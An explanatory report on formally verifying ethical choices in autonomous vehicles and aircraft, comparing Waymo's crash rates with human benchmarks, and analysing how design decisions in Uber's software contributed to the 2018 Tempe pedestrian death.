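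In one scenario, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off. Turning left risks damaging the aircraft and the runway lights, turning right risks damaging the aircraft and hitting a member of staff, and continuing straight risks hitting a crewed aircraft crossing the runway. The researchers ranked hitting a crewed aircraft as the worst violation, followed by hitting a person, hitting airport equipment and damaging the aircraft itself. The agent chooses the plan whose worst violation is least serious, so it turns left. If plans tie on their worst violation, it compares their other violations.

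A simpler, invented example has two principles: do not hit a person, and do not damage property. Hitting a person is worse. Someone has stepped in front of a car, which has three plans:

| Plan | Hits a person | Damages property |
|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | Yes | No |
| Swerve left into a parked car | No | Yes |
| Swerve right through a fence | Yes | Yes |

The agent swerves left. If a van blocks that route, the agent brakes in its lane, because swerving right would damage property as well as hit a person.

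To prove that the agent always chooses this way, an analyst can let each plan violate neither principle, either one, or both. With three plans, that makes 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, combinations. The model checker runs the agent on all of them and tests properties such as this one, where the square means "always" and the arrow means "if … then":

□ (the selected plan hits a person → every available plan hits a person)

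A second property is that if the selected plan damages property, every available plan violates at least one principle. An agent can satisfy both properties and still choose a worse plan than necessary. Suppose the car can only brake or swerve right. Swerving right is worse, but it satisfies both properties because braking also hits a person. The analyst therefore needs a third property, that if the selected plan violates both principles, so does every available plan.

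The properties that Dennis and colleagues list for another scenario have the same gap. An intruding aircraft is approaching head-on, and the uncrewed aircraft has already tried the turn that the rules require. The researchers verified four properties, each in under half a minute and over 54 states. Together, they imply that if the chosen plan violates a principle, every untried alternative violates one at least as serious. An emergency landing violates three principles, while returning to base violates only the most serious of those three, yet all four properties would still hold if the aircraft chose the emergency landing. The researchers say that verifying further properties of this kind can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option.

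Even a complete proof of this sort would not show that the agent minimises harm. The agent checks only whether a plan risks violating a principle, not how likely the violation is or how many people it would hurt. It would choose a plan certain to destroy a building over one with a one-in-a-million chance of bruising a pedestrian, and it would treat endangering ten people as no worse than endangering one. The rule is closer to the German priority of people over property than to a calculation of total expected harm.

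### The ethical governor

An ethical governor checks a machine's plans before the machine carries them out. Ronald Arkin and colleagues proposed one for military uncrewed aircraft. It blocks any plan that violates a set of ethical constraints. Because the governor is separate from the software that produces the plans, an analyst can verify it without analysing that software.

However, a vehicle may have no permitted plan. A car travelling at 100 km/h can't simply do nothing, so it also needs a way to choose among bad options.

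Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, studied a governor called a "consequence engine". It simulates every available action, keeps those with the least bad outcome for humans, and then narrows these to the ones least bad for the robot. The researchers gave the engine four abstract actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four bad outcomes: a human falling into a hole, the robot falling into a hole, a human being in a collision, and the robot being in a collision. This produced 65,536 cases. A model checker confirmed that the engine selected an action that would put a human in the hole only if every other action would do so too.

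The researchers also used the engine to control a simulated robot on a grid of 25 squares with a hole in the middle. The robot had to reach a target while two simulated humans each had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole at every step. The robot could save a human by reaching them in time. The first human never fell in, but the second had about a 72 per cent chance of falling in.

The engine's priorities were working as intended. At the start, neither human was in immediate danger, so the robot went to the far corner, the closest it could safely get to its target. This often left the hole between the robot and the second human. Because the engine simulates only one action at a time, it could not predict when a harmless move would leave it with no good move later. A car could make the same mistake by driving quickly down a street of parked vehicles because no pedestrian is visible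 yet.

The grid is too crude for us to infer anything about real roads from the 72 per cent. However, arriving too late was also a problem in earlier experiments with small physical robots and a different version of the engine. The robot saved at least one of two "humans" in about 58 per cent of runs and both in only 9 per cent.

### Checks while the car is driving

Engineers can also build a check into the car that runs whenever the planner proposes a new path. One such check uses reachable sets, each containing every position that another road user could occupy at a given moment, within assumed limits on how they can move.

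Suppose a cyclist is travelling at 5 metres per second and can accelerate at up to 2 metres per second squared or brake at up to 4. She will be between 3 and 6 metres further on after one second, and between about 3 and 14 metres after two. The check tests whether the proposed path avoids these areas and leaves the car with a fallback, such as braking to a stop, that also avoids them. If so, the car takes the path; otherwise, it carries out the last fallback that passed. Pek and colleagues developed a check of this kind in 2020.

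The bell curves from Wale-Net can underestimate a rare swerve, but a reachable set includes the swerve if it falls within the assumed limits. However, the sets grow fast, so a car that avoided them completely would face the freezing robot problem. According to *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018), Althoff and colleagues therefore exclude behaviour that would make the other road user solely responsible for a crash. Their method then guarantees that the car will not cause a collision within the next one or two seconds.

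In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a related approach called responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, a driving technology company, and doubted that road testing alone could establish safety. They estimated that a car would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that its fatal crash rate was a thousandth of the human rate, and would have to start again after any change to its planning software.

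RSS has five rules. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must treat right of way as something others give, not something it can take, and it must be careful where visibility is limited. If it can avoid a crash without causing another one, it must do so. The first rule requires a minimum following distance:

d_min = v_r · ρ + ½ · a · ρ² + (v_r + ρ · a)² / (2 · b_min) − v_f² / (2 · b_max)

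Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car may accelerate at a rate of up to a, and it must then brake at b_min or harder. The front car brakes no harder than b_max. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car may need to stop, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

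Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b_min is 5 and b_max is 8. The rear car may need 54.35 metres to stop and the front car needs 25, so the minimum distance is 29.35 metres.

The proof works by induction. A car that starts at a safe distance can't hit the car ahead until that distance has become unsafe. As soon as it becomes unsafe, the rear car must respond as the rule requires. The formula ensures that the car will either regain a safe distance or stop without a collision. If it stops, it may not set off again until the distance is safe, so the same argument applies to the next stretch of driving.

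If the front car brakes harder than b_max, the proof no longer applies. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 metres per second squared, it stops in 20 metres, and a car that follows at the minimum distance and brakes at 5 metres per second squared hits it at about 25 km/h. Setting b_max higher makes such a collision less likely but requires larger gaps. With an infinite value, the following car would have to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values.

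Engineers can use the same condition to supervise another planner. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) describes a design in which the main planner drives as long as the condition holds. If the condition fails, a switch transfers control to a simpler program that carries out the proven response. The switch returns control to the main planner once the condition holds by a comfortable margin.

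### Not causing a crash

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues aim for RSS to ensure that a car is never part of the cause of a crash. RSS can't guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it. They also show that there would be no crashes if everyone followed the rules and the assumptions held. As *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) notes, the general proof constrains all traffic participants, not only the automated car. Human drivers will sometimes break these constraints, and then avoiding blame and minimising harm can require different actions.

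Suppose a pedestrian steps out too close for a car to stop, and the car can avoid her only by scraping an empty parked car. A planner that minimises injuries would scrape the parked car. RSS requires a car to avoid a crash only if it can do so without causing another, so it doesn't require this manoeuvre.

The need for a manageable proof also influenced the rules. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider requiring a car to speed up slightly when another approaches fast from behind. This might soften or prevent a collision, but it could conflict with the duty to brake for a car in front. Resolving such conflicts would require analysing all the vehicles together instead of one pair at a time, which takes more computation and a different kind of proof. The standard response therefore leaves this duty out.

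Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, translated part of RSS into deontic logic, a logic of obligations. Unlike the logic of necessity, in which anything that must be true is true, deontic logic allows for a car that ought to give way but fails to. They worked out what the translated rules imply, found that RSS allows a car to facilitate an accident, and concluded that the rules needed refining. They also developed a model checker that determines whether a system has a given obligation, and tried it on a self-driving controller from earlier research.

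### When the assumptions fail

The proof that an agent chooses the least unethical plan is weak evidence about the outcome unless the vehicle perceives the scene correctly, the labels on the plans are accurate, the list of plans is complete and the ranking is right.

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) claim only that their agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Fisher (2015) explained in a talk that verifying the agent shows what the system tries to do, not what it does. If a car's cameras miss a pedestrian beside the road, as perception systems have done in real crashes, the agent may swerve into her, and every property proved about it will still be true. RSS also depends on perception. In the example above, a car that is 25 metres behind another but measures the gap as 30 will register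 the distance as safe.

Labels can be wrong even when the vehicle detects everything in view. Dennis and colleagues wrote the uncrewed aircraft's plans and labels by hand for each scenario instead of building a general planner. On the road, software would have to produce them. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker point out in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) that applying a principle such as "Thou shalt not kill" requires knowledge of the relevant facts. Suppose a planner labels driving through a hedge as damage to property, but there is a playground behind it. The agent is then certain to drive through the hedge into the playground rather than hit one pedestrian, because its proven rule requires that choice.

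A proof about available plans also doesn't cover a better plan that the system never generated. If the car in the table could avoid both the pedestrian and the parked car by braking while steering slightly left, but its planner never generated that plan, it would hit the parked car and still satisfy all three properties. Similarly, the robot on the grid could only choose between single moves, so it could not evaluate a plan to stay near the humans until they were safe. The aircraft's agent also excludes any plan it has already tried for its current goal, even if a second attempt would work.

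The paper on the uncrewed aircraft contains a wrong ranking. In the text, hitting a crewed aircraft has the worst rank, 4, and damaging the uncrewed aircraft has the mildest, 1. The printed program for the brake failure reverses all four ranks. This is probably a misprint, since the researchers report that the agent turned left. An agent that used the printed ranks would continue straight towards the crewed aircraft, and a model checker would confirm that it had chosen the least unethical plan by those ranks.

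Other mistakes are harder to spot. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart home that would not evacuate people from a fire at night. Its software followed the principle of double effect, which forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The developers gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because lights use electricity. People needed the lights to find their way out, so the software ruled out the evacuation because it used a bad effect to achieve a good one. The reasoning worked as designed, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have missed the problem with the values if asked to approve them.

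They recommend proving that the reasoning mechanism works and also checking that its rules give the right answer in particular scenarios. The scenario checks tested whether a smart home always evacuated its occupants in a fire, by day or night, and whether an aircraft low on fuel would land on a public road only when no empty field was available. A scenario check would also catch the reversed ranks, as long as someone had specified that the aircraft should turn left. It helps much less with dilemmas on which people disagree, because nobody can specify the answer.

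### Software that learned to drive

These proofs work because the ethical rules are explicit. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) consider such rules best suited to limited domains where designers can predict the situations that will arise. A network trained to drive from data has no ranked list of principles to check, and Dennis and Fisher wrote that formally verifying ethics learned entirely from data may be beyond current methods. They suggest that a system could learn its priorities but store them as explicit rules and recheck them against standard scenarios as they change.

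The switch between a main planner and a proven response is another way to handle learned software. The main planner can be a neural network, since the guarantee depends on the safety condition and the response, not on how the planner works. But the guarantee covers only the crashes the condition is designed to prevent. While the condition holds, the network can still leave cyclists too little room or favour the car's passengers, so the switch does not prove that the network has the intended ethical objective. The condition also uses measured distances and speeds, which may come from another neural network.

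*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) extends verification to ethical decisions based on risk. It uses Petri nets, which are diagrams that represent a process by moving tokens between places. Accounting for risk could suit driving better than using labels that ignore probability. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes verifying ethical properties throughout an AI system's development, using adjustable priorities to resolve conflicts between them.

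*Formal Raising* also reports work by Priya and Rao, who expressed ethical requirements in a logic that covers both obligations and time. They used automated theorem proving to evaluate the approach on loan-prediction systems and on COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. These systems make one prediction about one person from a short list of facts, whereas a driving network works from camera images and makes many decisions a second, each affecting the next. Success with a loan model is therefore weak evidence that the same method would work for a car.

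## Harm on the road compared with human drivers

Crash records include failures that a proof doesn't cover because nobody thought to specify them. They also describe what happened to people, which is what a harm-minimising objective is meant to improve. But to tell whether a fleet reduces harm, an analyst must also estimate how many people human drivers would have hurt over the same miles.

### Making the rates comparable

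Crash counts alone are misleading when a fleet is growing. Waymo's reported crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, according to *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (L.A. Times, 2026). But the total distance its cars had driven in Los Angeles without a human driver also rose, from about 5 million miles by the end of 2024 to 67 million by June 2026. Analysts therefore divide crashes by miles driven and compare the result with a human benchmark, the estimated crash rate of human drivers under matching conditions.

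A company's records show how often its own vehicles crash, so the human benchmark must also count crashed vehicles, not crashes. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. US police records for 2022 show 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a company's record with the 1.9 figure would therefore understate how often human drivers crash by over 40 per cent.

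The comparison also has to match driving conditions. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and Waymo's driverless cars have done little of their driving on freeways, so the main studies exclude freeway driving for both Waymo and human drivers. Crash rates also vary between cities and between districts within a city.

Crash reporting is the hardest part to match between autonomous vehicles and human drivers. US drivers generally have to tell the police about a crash only if it injures someone or causes more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't report even those crashes because they want to protect their insurance premiums. About half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a news release from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US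 car insurers.

Companies with automated vehicles have the opposite problem. Since 2021 they have had to report crashes to the federal government, and until June 2025 these included any physical contact, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's velocity changed by less than one mile per hour.

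Researchers have tried correcting this mismatch both by removing minor incidents from the company's reports and by adding the missing crashes to the human total.

### Sixty-four crashes in fifty million miles

In the IIHS preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took companies' federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and filtered them to resemble police records.

| Stage | Number left |
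|---|---|
| Reports | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, without duplicates | 977 |
| Real crashes on public roads with the automation engaged | 736 |
| Crashes a person would probably or possibly have reported to the police | 159 |
| Those involving Waymo | 89 |
| Those involving Waymo with no human driver | 64 |

Narrowing the 736 crashes to 159 relied on judgement. The researchers read each report and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the vehicle had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They always answered "yes" if an airbag had deployed, and usually answered "no" if someone had complained of pain but then left the scene. To be cautious, they kept the crashes marked "maybe" as well as those marked "yes", which together made up 22 per cent of the total.

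They then compared the 64 crashes with police-reported crashes in the same urban areas.

| City | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
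| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall reduction runs from 60 to 75 per cent. The Austin figure is almost uninformative because it is based on only two crashes. The true rate there could be anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 81 per cent lower than that of human drivers. That figure is based on 14 crashes, and in another seven the reports didn't establish whether anyone was hurt. If all seven had caused injuries, the rate would still have been 72 per cent lower.

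The comparison depends heavily on this filtering. Driverless Waymo vehicles accounted for 372 of the 736 crashes. If the researchers had counted all 372, Waymo's rate would have been 7.4 per million miles, more than 80 per cent higher than the human rate. The two rates would be equal if the researchers had wrongly excluded 139 of the 308 Waymo crashes they left out, or nearly half.

Teoh and colleagues checked their judgements against signs of police involvement in the reports, which appeared in 68 per cent of the crashes marked "yes", 42 per cent of those marked "maybe" and 16 per cent of those marked "no". These shares suggest that they counted too few crashes, because the "no" group was very large and 16 per cent of it is a lot of crashes. They concluded instead that they had probably counted too many. If the same shares hold for driverless Waymo vehicles, the police were involved in about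 83 crashes, not 64, and Waymo's rate was 59 per cent below the human one. That advantage is smaller but still big, and it may be an underestimate, because the police may take more interest in a minor bump when one of the cars has no driver.

Arizona requires drivers to report crashes that cause as little as $300 of damage, so the human crash rate in Phoenix includes some crashes that wouldn't count in California or Texas. This makes Waymo look safer by comparison, because it drove more than half of its miles in Phoenix. The lower threshold should have little effect on the injury figures, though.

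The study's analysis is independent of Waymo, but it relies on mileage data that Waymo supplied and crash reports that Waymo wrote. Waymo or the government had partly blacked out many of those reports.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's researchers instead adjusted the human benchmark, raising it on the assumption that police records miss 32 per cent of injury crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million driverless miles, found significantly lower rates of crashes with any injury, with a serious injury and with an airbag deployment. The biggest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96 per cent less frequent (confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common than under human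 driving, although there were too few data on the rarer types to reliably detect an increase.

Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to the end of June 2026. Carscoops (2026) covered the release in September, in *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, and Waymo had published nothing newer by late November. These are the company's own figures:

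| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| An injury, in a pedestrian crash | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| An injury, in a cyclist crash | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| An injury, in a motorcycle crash | 43 | 8 | 82% |

The last three rows relate to the European experts' demand that no category of road user should face more risk than under conventional driving. The IIHS data included only three cyclist crashes, too few to show whether this demand was met for cyclists. The crash rate was 19 per cent above the human one, with a confidence interval from 62 per cent below to 269 per cent above. Waymo's larger sample is much more reassuring. However, the experts wanted every software update to meet the demand separately, and Waymo pools all its versions to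 get enough crashes for a statistical test.

The reductions for all injury crashes are almost identical in the two analyses, at 81 and 82 per cent, even though one method shrinks the automated count and the other enlarges the human one. This match is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the benchmarks for individual cities don't all agree. The middle column below divides the IIHS figures by 0.68, which is Waymo's correction for unreported crashes.

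| Human injury crashes per million miles | IIHS | IIHS, corrected | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 2.09 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction explains almost all of the difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still more than three times as high, probably because the two benchmarks cover different areas. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places where Waymo wasn't operating. Waymo uses county data and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and have many crashes.

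Waymo's approach is better in principle, because a taxi that works in the city centre should be compared with other drivers in the city centre. It also makes the result depend heavily on San Francisco, which accounts for more than half of the 1,024 expected injury crashes. Replacing Waymo's San Francisco benchmark with the corrected IIHS figure would lower the expected total to about 625. Waymo's 183 crashes would then be 71 per cent fewer than expected instead of 82 per cent, and no plausible benchmark would eliminate the advantage.

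### Empty cars, slow streets and dark roads

A human-driven car always has someone in it, but a robotaxi often travels empty between passengers. Of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty Waymo vehicle. Of those 31, 19 per cent caused a known or possible injury, compared with 45 per cent of the crashes in which the Waymo was occupied. If the crashes with empty vehicles had caused injuries as often as those with occupied ones, the 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes would have been about 74 per cent.

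Waymo notes that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbag deployments have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty seats are not the main reason injury crashes have fallen. An assessment of how well the software drives should still adjust for empty seats, but a count of how many people get hurt should not, because nobody can be hurt in a seat that is empty.

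But empty trips also add miles. Waymo argues that its service would have to increase total mileage by over 80 per cent before it caused more crashes overall. This understates the margin, because at 18 per cent of the human injury rate, Waymo's cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human mile they replaced before injuries rose overall.

Speed is harder to adjust for. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with about 10 per cent of human crashes where the police recorded the limit. None of Waymo's happened on roads with a limit above 45 mph. If Waymo's cars mostly use slow streets, their crashes will be milder however well they drive. But slow city streets also have many junctions and pedestrians, so they may produce more crashes per mile. Nobody has published mileage by speed limit for both groups, so the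 size of either effect is unknown.

Because of the same gap in the data, the share of crashes that happen at night does not show whether Waymo's cars drive worse in the dark. Forty-one per cent of their crashes took place in the dark, against 27 per cent of human ones, but they may also drive more of their miles then, since taxis do a lot of evening work. If 41 per cent of their miles were in the dark, they would be crashing at the same rate by day and by night. Human crash rates are generally higher late at night, so if Waymo's cars do drive a larger share of their miles at those hours, a benchmark that ignored the time of day would understate their advantage.

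Neither comparison covers freeways, so a good record on surface streets can't be assumed to carry over to them. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in Phoenix and other cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. In November, California ordered it to stop driving on the state's freeways, as KTVU (2026) reported in *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*.

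### Which drivers, and which companies

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues defend this as a measure of how people actually drive, but they add that beating it doesn't make a vehicle "safe". A parent choosing between a robotaxi and driving the children home sober would want a comparison with sober drivers.

There is no crash rate for attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. In a hypothetical case where impaired and distracted driving made up 10 per cent of miles and caused half of all injury crashes, everyone else's rate would be 56 per cent of the average. Compared with those drivers, Waymo's 82 per cent reduction would shrink to 68 per cent. Waymo would lose its advantage only if careful drivers had less than a fifth as many crashes per mile as the average driver.

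Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but this seems to explain very little of the difference in injury claims. An insurance study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo had 92 per cent fewer such claims than human drivers in general and 90 per cent fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

These results apply only to Waymo. Cruise, which stopped driverless operation in October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes that met the IIHS standard, compared with Waymo's 64, but it didn't publish the mileage needed to compare their crash rates. Zoox and other operators had 20 crashes between them, including those with a safety driver, and didn't publish their mileage either. A company with a poor record has less reason to publish its mileage, so it would be unwise to treat Waymo as typical of the industry.

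### Being in a crash and causing one

In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Arizona ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle and fell into the road. An oncoming car hit him and drove away, and he died in hospital. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, a Tucson news report, bases this account on the incident report. The federal data classify the incident as a fatal crash involving an automated vehicle.

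Involvement of this kind is very common. *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an article in the newsletter Understanding AI, reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that involved an injury or an airbag deployment. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 more, somebody hit it from another direction. The review relied on Waymo's own accounts, but Teoh and colleagues reached a similar view of their sample, judging that the Waymo was, or may have been, the main contributor in 10 of the 64 crashes.

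Crashes that were not the autonomous vehicle's fault belong in the count, because the human benchmark also includes crashes that were not the driver's fault. Legal fault can also miss part of the cause. A car that brakes hard for no reason may not be legally responsible when the driver behind fails to stop, yet smoother driving would have prevented the collision. To determine whether the Waymo vehicle contributed to the motorcyclist's death, an investigator would need to know whether he would have hit an ordinary car in the same place.

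In the IIHS data, Waymo's rate of two-vehicle crashes was 64 per cent lower than the human rate. If one driver causes each two-vehicle crash, a fleet that never caused one but was hit as often as anyone else would have a rate 50 per cent below average. So if Waymo's roads were no easier, its cars must also be avoiding some crashes that other drivers would have caused. They were hit from behind 40 per cent less often too, but there were only 13 such crashes and the confidence interval just includes no difference.

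An automated car can contribute to a crash without being in it. In October 2025 a Waymo vehicle that was not supposed to use freeways took a wrong turn onto one near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right-hand lane. A driver who tried to go round it hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Waymo includes a crash in its comparison only if something touched its vehicle. This is fair because police data also leave out untouched vehicles, but the comparison would still miss some harm if automated cars stop in awkward places more often than human drivers do. Understanding AI found that Waymo's mistakes were nearly always overcautious ones like this.

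### Too few deaths to count

Deaths matter most and give the least statistical information. If a fleet has a constant rate of λ fatal crashes per mile, the chance that it drives m miles without one is:

P(0) = e^(−λm)

An analyst can reject a rate with 95 per cent confidence if it would give this result less than 5 per cent of the time, which happens when λm is above about 3. A fleet with no fatal crashes in 271 million miles could therefore claim only that its rate was below 3 divided by 271 million, or about 1.1 per 100 million miles. The US death rate for all driving was about 1.2 per 100 million miles in 2024, according to federal estimates, so having no fatal crashes over that distance would barely show that the fleet was better than average.

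By early October 2026, driverless Waymo vehicles had been in three fatal crashes, and the L.A. Times reported that Waymo didn't appear to be at fault in any of them. The first was in San Francisco in January 2025, when a collision involving at least five other vehicles and an empty Waymo killed one person. The second was the crash involving the motorcyclist. The third was in Dallas in August 2026. Police said a car hit a man, who then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, 2026, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*).

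Two of these fall within the 271 million miles, a rate of 0.74 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The true rate could be as high as 2.3 at the same level of confidence.

The national death rate is a poor comparison because it includes freeways and rural roads, and counts people killed rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. The IIHS data allow a closer one. Human drivers in the four cities were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, excluding freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271 million miles would produce about six. If Waymo's cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, they would still have two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time. This is suggestive, but it just misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, and Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths. If both the mileage and the number of fatal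 crashes doubled, the chance would drop below 1 per cent.

The much larger reduction in serious injuries makes it likely that Waymo's cars also prevent deaths, but it may not be safe to assume a 95 per cent reduction in both. In all three fatal crashes, somebody else seems to have created the danger, and a car has only a limited ability to avoid being hit by another vehicle. Waymo has tried to fill the gap in evidence on deaths by simulating real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. It reports that its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver.

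### Safe driving without an ethical objective

Germany requires a positive risk balance, which means only that automated driving must cause less harm than human driving. Crash rates are the right evidence for this, and they strongly support the claim that Waymo meets the requirement on surface streets in these cities, at least for injuries.

These results are much weaker evidence that a planner minimises harm, because good sensors and a careful choice of roads can make a fleet safer whatever the planner's objective. Waymo also designs its software to obey speed limits and requires passengers to wear seat belts, which would reduce injuries even if the planner were designed to protect only its own passengers. Its crash data do not show how the planner weighs one person's safety against another's.

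Waymo reports a 93 per cent reduction in pedestrian injury crashes, more than for any other group in the table. This could be because its planner gives pedestrians extra weight, or equally because human drivers often hit pedestrians through failing to notice them, whereas the software usually detects them.

An experiment could separate these explanations, but it would require a very large number of miles. A company could randomly assign two planners to otherwise identical cars, one weighting everybody's risk equally and one favouring the passengers. If the first had 183 injury crashes in 271 million miles, like Waymo's fleet, and the second had 10 per cent more, the second would have 201. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 20 between two such fleets, so a gap of 18 would not show that the planners differed. For the experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the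 difference, each planner would need to drive about 2.5 billion miles. The company would meanwhile report that both fleets had cut injuries by about 80 per cent.

Crash data can rule out some objectives. A planner that gave no weight to pedestrians' safety would be unlikely to injure so few of them, however good its sensors were. But many different weights would fit the record about equally well, just as one medium-width pass of a cyclist was consistent with a small weight on her safety or a weight three times as large.

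## Crashes that followed from design decisions

Investigating a single event can reveal more about a planner's priorities than crash totals can, because investigators can often obtain the vehicle's logs, which record what the software detected, what it predicted and which rule it applied. Uber, Cruise and Waymo have each had an event on American roads that produced enough official material to show where the result differed from the aim of safety.

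### Five seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software, with a paid operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

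The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software tracked her from then on but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two |
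| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane. It discarded those positions whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as a new object with no known direction. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

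The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation where avoiding a collision would require a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, or a rate of increase in deceleration, known as jerk, of more than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software did not brake for one second, which Uber called action suppression. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could cause violent manoeuvres for no reason. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, and gave the operator time to take over, but nothing alerted her that it had begun.

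After the pause, the car still couldn't avoid the woman within its braking limits. Uber had programmed it to sound an alert and slow down gradually in that case. The software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that would prevent a collision, but not if it would only make the collision less severe. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at about 39 mph.

### What the pause cost

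The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the pause began. Police determined that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a much lower speed.

Removing the pause alone would have achieved much less. With the jerk limit still in place, the car would have hit her at about 35 mph. To stop within both limits, it would have had to start braking roughly 2.1 seconds before impact. The jerk limit and the decision not to brake just to make a crash less severe mattered at least as much as the pause, which has attracted a good deal of attention.

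Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable, because needless hard braking can injure passengers or cause a rear-end collision. But whether it justified the pause before braking depends on how common false alarms were. Suppose a needless emergency stop has a harm score of 0.01, hitting a pedestrian at full speed 0.8, and hitting one after hard braking 0.1. With these invented scores, braking has the lower expected harm unless false alarms outnumber real ones by more than 70 to one. An experimental system might have had that many false alarms, but then Uber needed better detection before testing on public roads at night.

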